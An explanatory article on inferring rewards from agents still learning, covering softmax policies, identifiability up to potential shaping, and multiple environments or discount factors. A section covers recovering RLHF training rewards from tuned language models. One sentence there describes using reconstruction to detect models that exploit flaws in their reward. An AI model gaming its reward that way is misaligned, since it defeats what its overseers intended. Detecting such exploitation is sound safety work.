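# Inferring the reward of a learner that converges to a softmax-optimal policy: what can and cannot be recovered

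## The problem of inferring a reward from an agent that is still learning

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer uses a record of an agent's behaviour to infer the rewards the agent is trying to obtain. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more. The inverse problem is useful mainly when nobody can write the rewards down in advance, which is usually the case when the agent is a person. Most methods assume that the agent has finished learning and acts well, or nearly so. A smaller literature, which took shape around 2019, studies agents that are still improving while the observer watches.

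A person who has just joined a film service may not yet know which genres they like. Over the first few weeks they try thrillers, comedies and documentaries, and only they feel how much they enjoy each film. The service's recommender records what they choose and has to infer their taste from those choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) motivates the problem with a similar viewer, who samples a range of genres before deciding that thrillers are best.

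Recommender systems have usually assumed that users already know what every item is worth to them. Yao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, call this the omniscient user assumption and argue that treating a novice's errors as random noise does not fix it. Random noise averages out as data accumulate, but a novice's errors depend on what they have already watched and can persist. For example, a viewer who wrongly expects to dislike thrillers keeps turning them down, and so never has the experience that would correct the mistake. In the setting of *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021), the recommender also sees only whether the user accepts or rejects an item, and not the enjoyment that the user learns from.

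### The terms

The *learner* is an agent that acts, receives rewards and improves, and the *observer* sees the learner's actions but never its rewards. Both terms come from *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019), which illustrates the problem with a board game. Alice learns by playing against her grandfather, while Bob, who shares no language with either of them, watches her improve and tries to work out what counts as winning.

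A *reward function* gives a number to each action or, if the reward also depends on the learner's situation, called the *state*, to each action in each state. The true reward function is R*. The film case has only one state, since the viewer chooses from the same genres every evening. Researchers call problems with only one state bandits, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) introduces its problem with a casino example, in which you watch a friend spread coins over the machines and try to infer what the friend believes each machine pays.

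A *policy* is the set of probabilities with which an agent chooses each action in each state. With more than one state, the immediate reward of an action can mislead, because the action also affects what comes next. A racing driver who brakes before a bend loses time at first but gains it back on the straight. The *action value*, written Q, is the total reward that an agent can expect from taking an action in a state and acting well afterwards. The film viewer's choice tonight does not alter tomorrow's options, so in that case comparing action values is equivalent to comparing rewards.

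A learner's *regret* is the total reward it has lost by not always acting optimally. If a thriller is worth 1 to the viewer and a comedy 0.5, each evening spent on a comedy adds 0.5 to the regret. A *no-regret learner* is one whose average regret per round tends to zero. Its total regret can keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

Finally, a reward function is *identifiable* if no other reward function would produce the same observable behaviour. Reward functions are often not identifiable. Suppose the viewer picks thrillers every evening. Rewards of 1 for thrillers, 0.5 for comedies and 0 for documentaries would explain that, and so would rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.9. As Jacq and colleagues point out, a reward of zero for everything would also explain it, because every policy is then optimal.

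Behaviour may also identify the reward only partly, fixing the order of the actions but not the gaps between their rewards. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, stress that estimating the gaps is much harder than estimating the order. The gaps can change what the recommender should offer. Suppose it can offer either a comedy or an unclassified film that has a 60% chance of being a thriller and a 40% chance of being a documentary. If a thriller is worth 1, a comedy 0.5 and a documentary 0, the unclassified film has an expected reward of 0.6 and is the better choice. If a comedy were worth 0.9, the comedy would be better, although the order of the three genres would be the same.

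### Why the standard problem assumes an expert

The usual reason for inferring a reward instead of copying the agent's behaviour is that rewards carry over to new circumstances. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the purpose as forecasting what an agent will do, possibly in a different environment. A copied policy is of little help when the environment changes, because the best actions may change too.

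Inferring rewards from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are related, and the traditional one is that the agent already acts optimally. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Later methods relaxed this to behaviour that is optimal apart from some noise. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* that even the relaxed version assumes that the person knows the value of the available actions, at least well enough to pick the best ones, and that their preferences stay fixed. Under those conditions, if you arrange your desk one way more often than another, a household robot can reasonably conclude that you prefer it that way. But if you have just moved in, you may be trying out arrangements to see what works, and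 the same robot would mistake an experiment for a preference. Chan and colleagues call "inverse reinforcement learning" something of a misnomer, because its standard assumptions do not describe an agent that is doing reinforcement learning.

An observer cannot always avoid this problem by waiting until the agent has finished learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) gives the example of several agents learning side by side. To cooperate or compete, each needs to know what the others want before any of them has become an expert. Waiting may also lose evidence. The same paper describes a driver learning a new circuit, who gets into dangerous situations that an expert would never enter. Someone who watches only the expert sees a narrow strip of the track and has no evidence about the reward elsewhere.

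The computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning to AI researchers in 1998. Guo and colleagues report that he described its goal as outputting the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, and that he asked whether one could determine that function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". His paper with Andrew Ng two years later dealt with optimal behaviour, as did much of the later work. Guo and colleagues returned to the 1998 question for bandits, and Russell co-wrote the 2026 paper by Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

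### Softmax choice and a running example

If learners always ended up choosing the best action and nothing else, their final behaviour would say very little about the alternatives. A common model of human choice is more forgiving. Under a *softmax policy*, also called a Boltzmann policy, better actions are more likely but every action keeps some probability. For a single state the formula is

p(a) = exp(β R(a)) / Σ_b exp(β R(b)),

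where p(a) is the probability of action a, the sum in the denominator runs over all available actions b, and β is the *inverse temperature*, a number from zero upwards that sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. Where there are several states, the action value Q(s, a) takes the place of R(a), and the formula applies in each state s separately.

Give the three genres the rewards already used, 1 for thrillers, 0.5 for comedies and 0 for documentaries, and let β = 2. The exponentials are e² ≈ 7.389, e¹ ≈ 2.718 and e⁰ = 1, which add up to about 11.107. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The viewer watches a thriller on two evenings out of three and a documentary about once in eleven. Other values of β give very different viewers with exactly the same tastes:

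| Genre | Reward | β = 0 | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 1 | 0.333 | 0.665 | 0.9933 |
| Comedy | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.245 | 0.0067 |
| Documentary | 0 | 0.333 | 0.090 | 0.000045 |

At β = 0 the rewards don't influence the choices, so an observer can learn nothing about the rewards. At β = 10 the viewer picks a comedy about once in 150 evenings and a documentary about once in 22,000. The observer can easily identify the favourite but will struggle to infer anything else. If documentaries were worth −0.5 instead of 0, their probability would drop from 0.000045 to about 0.0000003, a change that no realistic viewing history would show. Petriconi and colleagues make the general point that once a learner concentrates on one action, many different reward gaps lead to practically the same behaviour.

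*Predicting continuous outcomes*, a study of how people learn to make numerical predictions, notes that researchers often use the softmax rule when people choose among several discrete options. The rule is convenient, but the meaning of β is not always clear. *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* observes that a low β may reflect random or exploratory choice, or may mean that the model fails to capture what the participants are doing. The study also compares a model with constant β to one in which β changes over the trials. If β can change, an observer has at least two explanations for a viewer's drift towards thrillers. The viewer could be learning how good thrillers are, or could have known from the start and be growing more decisive.

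The softmax formula does not itself describe learning, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues state explicitly. They treat it as a model of an agent's inability to optimise fully, and they add learning by having the learner choose according to its current *estimates* of the rewards, which they assume approach the true values over time. Suppose that early on, after a dull thriller and a lucky run of comedies, the viewer's estimates are 0.2 for thrillers, 0.6 for comedies and 0.4 for documentaries. With β = 2, the formula gives probabilities of about 0.21, 0.47 and 0.32. An observer who took these for settled preferences would rank comedies first and thrillers last. As the estimates improve, the probabilities move towards 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and they settle there if β stays at 2.

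A learner that converges to a softmax-optimal policy keeps choosing inferior options indefinitely. Even with perfect knowledge of their own taste, the viewer loses an average of about 0.21 of reward per evening by watching comedies and documentaries, so their regret grows in proportion to time and they are not a no-regret learner. This helps the observer, who learns about the inferior options from those choices.

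### Three separate questions

It helps to split Russell's question into parts, because the answers rest on different assumptions.

One part of the problem is how much of the reward function the final policy determines, assuming the observer knows the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 without sampling error or leftover traces of learning. This question is purely mathematical. It becomes harder with several states, partly because potential shaping can use a function of the states to change the reward without changing the behaviour.

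The path a learner takes to its final policy can also carry information about the reward. A learner makes mistakes and corrects them, and so, in the words of Jacq and colleagues, shows "what must be avoided" as well as what must be done. Guo and colleagues add that when a learner gives up on an option may indicate how bad that option is. How much this timing reveals depends on how the learner learns. For example, a viewer who samples genres at random for a fixed trial month and then commits to the apparent favourite gives up on all the others on the same day, so the timing doesn't show which were nearly as good and which were far worse.

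With finite data, observers have to estimate choice probabilities from counts. In 100 evenings at β = 2, a viewer with settled tastes would watch about nine documentaries, but any number from three to fifteen would be unsurprising. A real record would also include early evenings when the viewer's estimates were still wrong. Estimation is far harder at β = 10. Someone who knew the policy exactly could tell a documentary reward of 0 from one of −0.5, because the probability of choosing a documentary would be 0.000045 in the first case and 0.0000003 in the second. But an observer who watched a settled viewer for 1,000 evenings would have about a 96% chance of never seeing a documentary chosen.

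## What a fully known softmax policy reveals about the reward

Suppose the film viewer has finished learning, and the observer knows exactly how likely they are to choose each genre. If the observer also knows β, the differences between the rewards follow from a short calculation. Taking the natural logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log p(a) = β R(a) − log Σ_c exp(β R(c)).

The last term is the same for every action, so it disappears when you subtract the equation for one action from the equation for another. This leaves

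R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) log(p(a) / p(b)).

At β = 2, the viewer's probabilities were 0.665 for thrillers, 0.245 for comedies and 0.090 for documentaries. Thrillers are about 2.7 times as likely as comedies, and the logarithm of that ratio is 1. Dividing by β gives a reward gap of 0.5. Thrillers are about 7.4 times as likely as documentaries, so the logarithm is 2 and the reward gap is 1. Both gaps match the true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.

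The policy does not reveal the overall level of the rewards. Rewards of 11, 10.5 and 10 would produce the same choices, because adding a constant to every reward multiplies every exponential in the softmax formula by the same factor, which cancels. The constant would matter for predicting whether the viewer would rather go for a walk, but to learn that, the observer would need to see choices in which a walk was one of the options.

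If the observer doesn't know β, they also can't determine the scale of the rewards, because β and the rewards appear in the formula only as a product. A viewer with β = 2 and rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 behaves exactly like one with β = 1 and rewards of 2, 1 and 0. An observer who assumes the wrong β therefore gets every gap between rewards wrong by the same factor, but the ratios between the gaps are still correct. For some purposes, these ratios are enough. For example, the unclassified film, with its 60% chance of being a thriller and 40% chance of being a documentary, has a higher expected reward than a comedy if comedies lie less than 60% of the way up from documentaries to thrillers. The viewer's probabilities imply that comedies lie exactly halfway, whatever β is, so the unclassified film is better. The observer needs β only to compare the gaps with something outside these choices, such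 as the price of a film.

A perfect viewer, who watches only thrillers, reveals much less about the reward. Their choices give only two inequalities, whereas the softmax viewer's choices give two equations that determine the two reward gaps.

An agent's mistakes can be more informative than flawless behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for people who compare pairs of behaviours. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the options, whereas softmax errors also reveal how far apart their values are, because people choose the worse option more often when the values are close. The paper cautions that this depends heavily on the errors having precisely the assumed form, and on unlimited data.

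### Two kinds of softmax policy

With several states, agents usually weigh later rewards against immediate ones using a *discount factor* γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now.

The action values in the softmax formula are calculated as if the agent acts well afterwards. "Acting well" has two possible meanings here, which lead to different policies.

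In the first version, which Skalse and colleagues call Boltzmann-rational, the agent evaluates each action as if it will act optimally from the next step on, then applies the softmax formula to those optimal action values. This is slightly inconsistent, because the agent will also choose noisily at later steps.

The second version is the *entropy-regularised* optimal policy. Here the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness. At each step the bonus is 1/β times the entropy of its choice, −Σ p(a) log p(a), which is zero if the agent is certain to take one action and largest if all actions are equally likely. The best policy for this combined objective is again a softmax, but its action values take the agent's own future randomness into account and include the future bonuses. Researchers call them soft action values. They satisfy

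Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(β Q(s, a)),

where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and V(s) is the soft value of being in state s.

With only one state, the two versions are identical. Every action leads back to the same state, so future value adds the same amount to each action value and cancels in the softmax.

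### Every function of states gives another reward

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch describe all the rewards that fit a given entropy-regularised policy. The first half of the argument is a rearrangement. Since V(s) is the logarithm of the softmax denominator divided by β, the policy is π(a | s) = exp(β (Q(s, a) − V(s))). Taking logarithms and substituting the definition of Q gives

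R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The observer knows γ, T and the first term on the right, but not V. Any reward that explains the policy must have this form for some V.

The second half is less obvious. You can put *any* function v of the states in place of V, and the resulting reward will produce the same policy. To prove this, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch define R by the formula with v in it, and then ask what soft value function V this reward really has. Let g(s) = β (V(s) − v(s)) be the discrepancy. Substituting R into the equation for V gives

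exp(g(s)) = Σ_a π(a | s) exp(γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) g(s′)).

The right-hand side is an average, so it lies between exp(γ × the smallest g) and exp(γ × the largest g). At the state where g is smallest, the equation therefore implies that the smallest g is at least γ times itself. Since γ is less than 1, the smallest g cannot be negative. By the same reasoning, the largest g cannot be positive. So g is zero everywhere, V equals v, and the policy is the one the observer saw.

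Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions there are n × k rewards. The policy supplies n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state.

### A two-state example

Each morning a person either runs or rests. They are fit the day after a run and unfit the day after a rest. They run on 80% of mornings when fit and 50% when unfit. Let β = 2 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, γ = 0.5.

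Setting v to zero in both states gives the simplest reward, which is half the logarithm of each probability. We get another reward by setting v to 2 for fit and 0 for unfit. Running while fit then earns −0.112 + 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.888, and the other three rewards are calculated the same way.

| State and action | Probability | Reward if v = 0 in both states | Reward if v = 2 for fit, 0 for unfit |
|---|---|---|---|
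| Fit, run | 0.8 | −0.112 | 0.888 |
| Fit, rest | 0.2 | −0.805 | 1.195 |
| Unfit, run | 0.5 | −0.347 | −1.347 |
| Unfit, rest | 0.5 | −0.347 | −0.347 |

The two columns describe people with very different tastes. In the first, the person likes running more than resting when fit and is indifferent when unfit. In the second, running is a chore in both states, and the person puts up with it because being fit is pleasant. An observer could not tell which is right from the record of runs and rests, however long it was.

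You can check the second column by working forwards. Running while fit has a soft action value of 0.888 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.888, and resting has 1.195 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.195. The difference is 0.693, and multiplying by β gives 1.386. Since exp(1.386) = 4, running is four times as likely as resting, as observed. In general, the log-ratio formula from the one-state case still holds for soft action values within a state, but not for immediate rewards, because the observer cannot separate an action's immediate reward from its effect on future value.

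If v has the same value c in every state, each reward goes up by (1 − γ)c, which is the free constant from the film example. Choices of v that vary between states add an ambiguity that a single-state problem doesn't have.

The first column is the one that an observer would get by treating the logarithm of the choice probability as the reward. According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, many existing methods tacitly do something close to this, and so assume an agent that is *myopic*, meaning that it ignores the future. The resulting reward does fit the behaviour. But it may fail badly in a new environment, which is where an inferred reward is supposed to be useful. Suppose a new drug keeps the person fit whether they run or not. With the first reward they would go on running on 80% of mornings. With the second they would run on only about 35%, since the run no longer buys them anything. (Watching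 them in this second environment would show which reward was correct, and observing the same tastes under a different discount factor can help in a similar way.)

The same rewards also produce different probabilities under the two kinds of softmax policy. A Boltzmann-rational person with the rewards in the second column would run on about 83.5% of mornings when fit and 55.8% when unfit, instead of 80% and 50%, because they expect to act perfectly in future and so put a higher value on being fit. An observer who knows the probabilities exactly but assumes the wrong kind of softmax will therefore infer the wrong set of rewards.

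### Potential shaping and redistribution

The two reward columns differ by *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999 as a way to change a reward without changing the best policy. You choose a function of states Φ, called the potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′. Setting Φ = −v gives the v(s) − γv(s′) in the example.

Shaping does not change behaviour because the added terms cancel along any path. Moving into the fit state adds γΦ(fit). The next move, out of the fit state, subtracts Φ(fit), which is γΦ(fit) when discounted back to the first step. In the long run, only −Φ of the starting state remains, which no action can change.

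Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a known environment and a known β, the Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution over next states. The same is true of entropy-regularised policies. In both cases, shaping shifts all the action values in a state by the same amount, which does not change the softmax probabilities.

Redistribution arises only when the reward may depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. Suppose a run makes the person fit with a probability of 80%. A reward of 1 for every run has the same average as a reward of 1.25 when the run works and 0 when it doesn't, or 0 when it works and 5 when it doesn't. The person chooses before knowing the outcome, so their behaviour depends only on the average. The reward for an outcome that never happens can be anything, because it doesn't affect the average.

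Redistribution can have large effects when the environment changes. Take a reward of 199 for a run that works and −791 for one that fails. At an 80% success rate the average is 1, as before. If better shoes raise the success rate to 90%, the average jumps to 100. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, the true reward can be redistributed to have any average in the new environment. An observer could therefore infer a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly and still have no guarantee that it fits the new behaviour. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, as in the runner table, redistribution is impossible and shaping is the only remaining ambiguity.

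Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the observer will use the reward. All the rewards that fit a softmax policy have the same optimal actions in the environment where the observer watched the agent. A coach who only wants to tell the runner which actions are best there can use any of these rewards.

An endless record of a softmax agent's behavior would eventually include every action in every state the agent can reach, so counting how often the agent takes each action would give its exact policy in those states. The record would contain nothing about states the agent cannot reach, and Skalse and colleagues note that the rewards in those states also remain undetermined.

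### Continuous states and actions

The proofs above assume a finite number of states and actions, which excludes tasks such as driving a racing car, where position, speed and steering angle vary continuously. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result for entropy-regularised policies to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

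The answer is nearly the same. Two rewards lead to the same distribution over complete records of behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping, apart from differences that the agent has zero probability of encountering. This exception is needed because any single position in a continuous space has probability zero, so changing the reward at one exact point on the track doesn't change the distribution. Here the reward and the potential may both change from step to step, but the potential after the last step must be zero.

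Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features. In the racing case these might be speed, distance from the edge of the track and fuel use, with unknown weights. The observer can detect any change in the weights unless it amounts to potential shaping. The undetectable changes are the same whatever the true weights are. The loss function that the observer minimises is flat along these changes, so in principle the observer can calculate them. If no combination of the features amounts to shaping, the policy determines all the weights.

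### Language models tuned with a penalty

With language models, an observer can come fairly close to the ideal conditions. Developers often tune a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a separate *reward model* to predict which responses people prefer, then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. To keep it from drifting too far from the original, called the reference model, they subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the two, which measures how much their probability distributions over responses differ.

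Treat the prompt x as the state and the whole response y as a single action. Let λ be the strength of the penalty. (Papers on language models usually call it β, but it plays the part of 1/β in the formulas above.) The policy that best trades off reward against penalty is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y) / λ) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a softmax policy that starts from the reference model's habits instead of from equal probabilities. Rearranging gives

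R(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + λ log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when you compare two responses to the same prompt. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues used this relation to treat any language model as an implicit reward model that scores each response by the first term on the right (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*).

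Inferring the reward requires comparing the tuned model with the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives response A with probability 0.1 and response B with probability 0.4, and the tuned model gives each with probability 0.3. Tuning tripled the probability of A and reduced that of B by a quarter, so with λ = 0.5 the reward for A must be about 0.69 higher than the reward for B. Looking only at the tuned model would lead to the wrong conclusion that the two responses were equally good.

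An experiment by Razin and colleagues is a more extreme example. They trained a small model, Pythia-1B, to score proposed routes through a network, where a correct route visits every point once and returns to the start. Its log-ratio scores separated correct from incorrect routes with 99.3% accuracy on new examples, but the model never produced a correct route when asked to generate one. A correct route outscores an incorrect one if its probability is higher relative to the reference model's, even if the model has almost no chance of producing either.

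However, using the ratio directly gives a lot of weight to changes in tiny probabilities. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) encounters this problem when it applies the ratio to single tokens, the words or word fragments that a model produces one at a time, because many tokens have tiny probabilities. If a token goes from one in a billion to one in ten million, the logarithm of its ratio is 4.6. A token that goes from 10% to 50% gets only 1.6, although that change is far more visible in what the model writes. The paper therefore multiplies each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. This ranks the changes more usefully, but the result is no longer the reward in the formula.

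Razin and colleagues find a different weakness in implicit reward models trained on preference data. They compared these with ordinary reward models built from the same six language models. The implicit models were less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, because they relied more on the particular tokens, but they were as accurate or more accurate when the subject changed to mathematics or code. So even where the formula is exact for the ideal policy, an actual model's log-ratios may vary with wording that the intended reward ignores.

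### Attempts to recover a training reward

An observer who can sample from both the tuned model and the reference model, but cannot see their probabilities, can still estimate the reward. If the observer receives one response from each model to the same prompt, in random order, the formula for π implies that the odds that the first response is the tuned model's are exp((R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)) / λ). Z(x) and the reference probabilities cancel. A network trained to pick out the tuned model's response will therefore learn scores that approximate the reward divided by λ, up to a constant for each prompt.

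In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a version of this method, with one tuned response and four reference responses per prompt, to detect models that exploit flaws in their reward. To test it, they tuned Llama-2-7B with five known reward models in turn and compared each reward with its reconstruction. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and both gave the higher score to the same response in 84% to 88% of pairs. More data helped up to a point, with the rank correlation rising from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs of responses to 0.89 with 50,000.

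Beigi and colleagues then tuned a fresh copy of the reference model with each reconstructed reward. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new model's responses to the original tuned model's in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference. This is good evidence that the reconstruction captures what drove the tuning, but weaker evidence about the exact reward, because any reward that differed only by a constant for each prompt would have done equally well on this test. Beigi and colleagues accept this and say they need only a reward that explains the change in behaviour.

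A method that places weaker requirements on the recovered reward can leave much of it undetermined. In an earlier study, *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tuned two small Pythia models to avoid toxic language, then looked for a reward that scored the tuned models' responses above the untuned models' by a margin. The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or not with accuracies of 84% and 89%, but these figures measure agreement with toxicity labels, not with the reward used in training. In a simpler experiment with toxic and harmless adjectives, the recovered reward identified 90% of the desired examples, but the rank correlation was only 0.40. The researchers also saved the reward at 60 points during one run. Eight of the saved versions classified text about equally well but gave quite different scores, with some mainly punishing toxic text and others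 mainly rewarding harmless text. Much as a perfect film viewer's choices reveal only the favourite genre, a margin determines only which response should score higher, and the size of the gap depends on the details of the fitting procedure.

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) responds to this ambiguity by estimating a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of a single one. It models the reward as a weighted sum of features of the response and updates the distribution over five rounds, each with new pairs of responses from tuned and untuned models. On a model tuned to be less toxic, the distribution narrowed from round to round. On a helpfulness task, the average reward under the distribution was higher for the tuned model's response in about 73% of pairs.

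They also used the estimated rewards to tune the original model again. With the estimate from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, straying from the topic and stopping abruptly. With estimates from later rounds, it reduced toxicity about as much as a model tuned on the true reward. Bou and colleagues attribute the early failure to non-identifiability. But by the formula for π, adding a constant to the reward for each prompt leaves the ideal tuned model unchanged, so the ambiguity that remains when the policy is fully known could not have caused the failure. More likely, one round of data was too little to estimate even the part of the reward that behaviour does determine, especially for odd responses that neither model had produced before.

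## Whether more observation removes the remaining ambiguity

Two very different rewards, related by potential shaping, can explain why the runner runs on 80% of mornings when fit and 50% when unfit. Under the *enjoyment* reward, the runner puts no value on fitness itself, while under the *fitness* reward, running is a chore that keeps them fit. Observing more mornings of the same kind can't show which reward is right, but other kinds of observation sometimes can.

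### Two discount factors or two environments

Suppose the observer also sees how the runner behaves when they care only about today, so that γ is 0 instead of 0.5. Under the enjoyment reward, their behavior doesn't change, because running had no future benefit to ignore. Under the fitness reward, they run on only 35% of fit mornings and 12% of unfit ones.

The observer can also calculate the reward from the two sets of percentages. At 80%, the soft action value of running exceeds that of resting by ½ log 4, or 0.693. At 35%, it is lower by 0.307. The immediate rewards are the same in both cases, so the difference of 1 must come from the future, which contributes 0.5 × (V(fit) − V(unfit)). Being fit is therefore worth 2 more than being unfit, which determines the reward up to a constant.

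In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove a general version. Each policy gives a formula for the reward that contains an unknown function of states. If the reward is the same in both cases, the two formulas must agree:

(1/β) log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_s′ T₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = (1/β) log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ_s′ T₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′).

With n states and k actions, this gives n × k linear equations in 2n unknowns. Adding a constant to the reward always produces another solution. If there are no others, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant. This happens when no shaping term, apart from a constant, leaves the policy unchanged in both settings.

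Cao, Cohen and Szpruch compared observing one policy with observing two, on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. Using one policy, with discount factor γ = 0.95, they found rewards that reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added a second policy, with γ = 0.25, they recovered the true reward up to a constant and a small numerical error.

The two settings can differ and still fail the condition. Suppose the observer then watches a more patient runner, with γ = 0.625, in a place where a run makes them fit only 80% of the time. Since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, the extra patience exactly offsets the lower chance of success. Under both rewards, the runner would again run on 80% of fit mornings and 50% of unfit ones, so the observer learns nothing new. If only the patience or only the success rate had changed, the observer could have worked out the reward.

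### Several experts

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's condition is awkward to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a routine calculation. They put the coefficients of the equations into a matrix and compute its rank, which is the number of independent equations. Two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. The test extends to any number of experts, and it also applies to a single agent whose environment changes, provided the agent adapts each time.

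Random environments seem to pass easily. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs with 18 states each, and every pair had the required rank of 35. But many realistic environments fail because they contain something the agent cannot influence. Suppose the runner's state also includes the weather. Adding 1 to every reward on sunny days changes none of their choices, since they cannot affect the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state includes such an *exogenous* variable, no number of experts can determine the reward. One of their examples is an economic model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates on its own. The model has 400 states, so the required rank was 799, but the actual rank was 552.

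Passing the rank test may not be enough if data are limited. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with a good state, worth 1, and a bad state, worth 0. In one environment, the agent lands in the good state 25% of the time, whatever it does. In the other, it lands there 75% of the time, except that one action in the bad state makes this slightly less likely. The pair of environments passes the test however small this reduction is.

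Suppose the effect is one percentage point. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, an agent that likes the good state avoids the harmful action about 50.2% of the time, while an agent with the opposite taste avoids it about 49.8% of the time. Telling them apart reliably would take about 200,000 choices. With fewer, an observer could easily infer a reward with the wrong sign. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in the good state, an observer using the wrong reward would predict that the agent leaves that state 64% of the time, instead of the 34% predicted from the right reward.

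Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with an angle between the two sets of shaping terms, one set for each environment. If the angle is small, some change to the reward barely affects behaviour in either environment, so small errors in fitting the behaviour can become large errors in the reward. In their grid experiments, one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. The stronger the winds, the larger the angle and the better the inferred reward worked in new conditions.

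An observer who can choose the environments should therefore choose them carefully. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that estimates which environment would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, then uses that environment for the next demonstration. In a test with 100 random mazes, one version of the method did as well with 20 demonstrations as an observer who cycled through the mazes did with 100. That version often picked mazes in which walls blocked off every goal. These mazes are informative because an agent with no goal in reach wanders evenly, which shows that it is indifferent between the squares it can get to.

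### A known deadline

A deadline can substitute for a second discount factor. If the runner's training ends on a known date, they choose on the last morning as if γ were 0, because there is no future to train for. On earlier mornings, they also consider the value of being fit for the rest of the period. One runner therefore provides several different policies, as long as the reward stays the same from day to day and the observer sees enough training periods to estimate each morning's policy.

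*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) works out when an observer can recover the rewards in deterministic environments, where an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome. In these environments, the probability that an entropy-regularised agent follows a particular path is proportional to the exponential of β times the path's total reward. Comparing the probabilities of two paths with the same starting point therefore gives the difference between their totals. The observer must then solve a set of linear equations, one per path, to find the rewards for single steps.

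Suppose the agent can get from any state to any other. Then the equations have a unique solution, up to a constant, for all long enough horizons exactly when the environment is *aperiodic*. This means that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every possible loop. One action that leaves the state unchanged is enough to make the environment aperiodic, because it creates a loop of length 1. The runner's environment has such a loop, since a fit person who runs is still fit the next day.

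The test fails for a pilot who alternates nights between Paris and Rome and chooses only the hotel, because every loop back to the same city takes an even number of nights. Adding 1 to the reward for every night in Paris raises the total for every possible itinerary by the same amount, so the pilot's choices can never show which city they prefer.

Kim and colleagues conclude that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values from its path through a maze should build the maze so that the mouse can stay where it is. Their result does not cover random outcomes, and they point out that if every action leads to a uniformly random state, an observer cannot tell from the agent's choices which states it likes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch extend the result to random outcomes, provided that in each state the agent has at least as many actions with independent effects as there are possible next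 states.

### Assumptions about the reward

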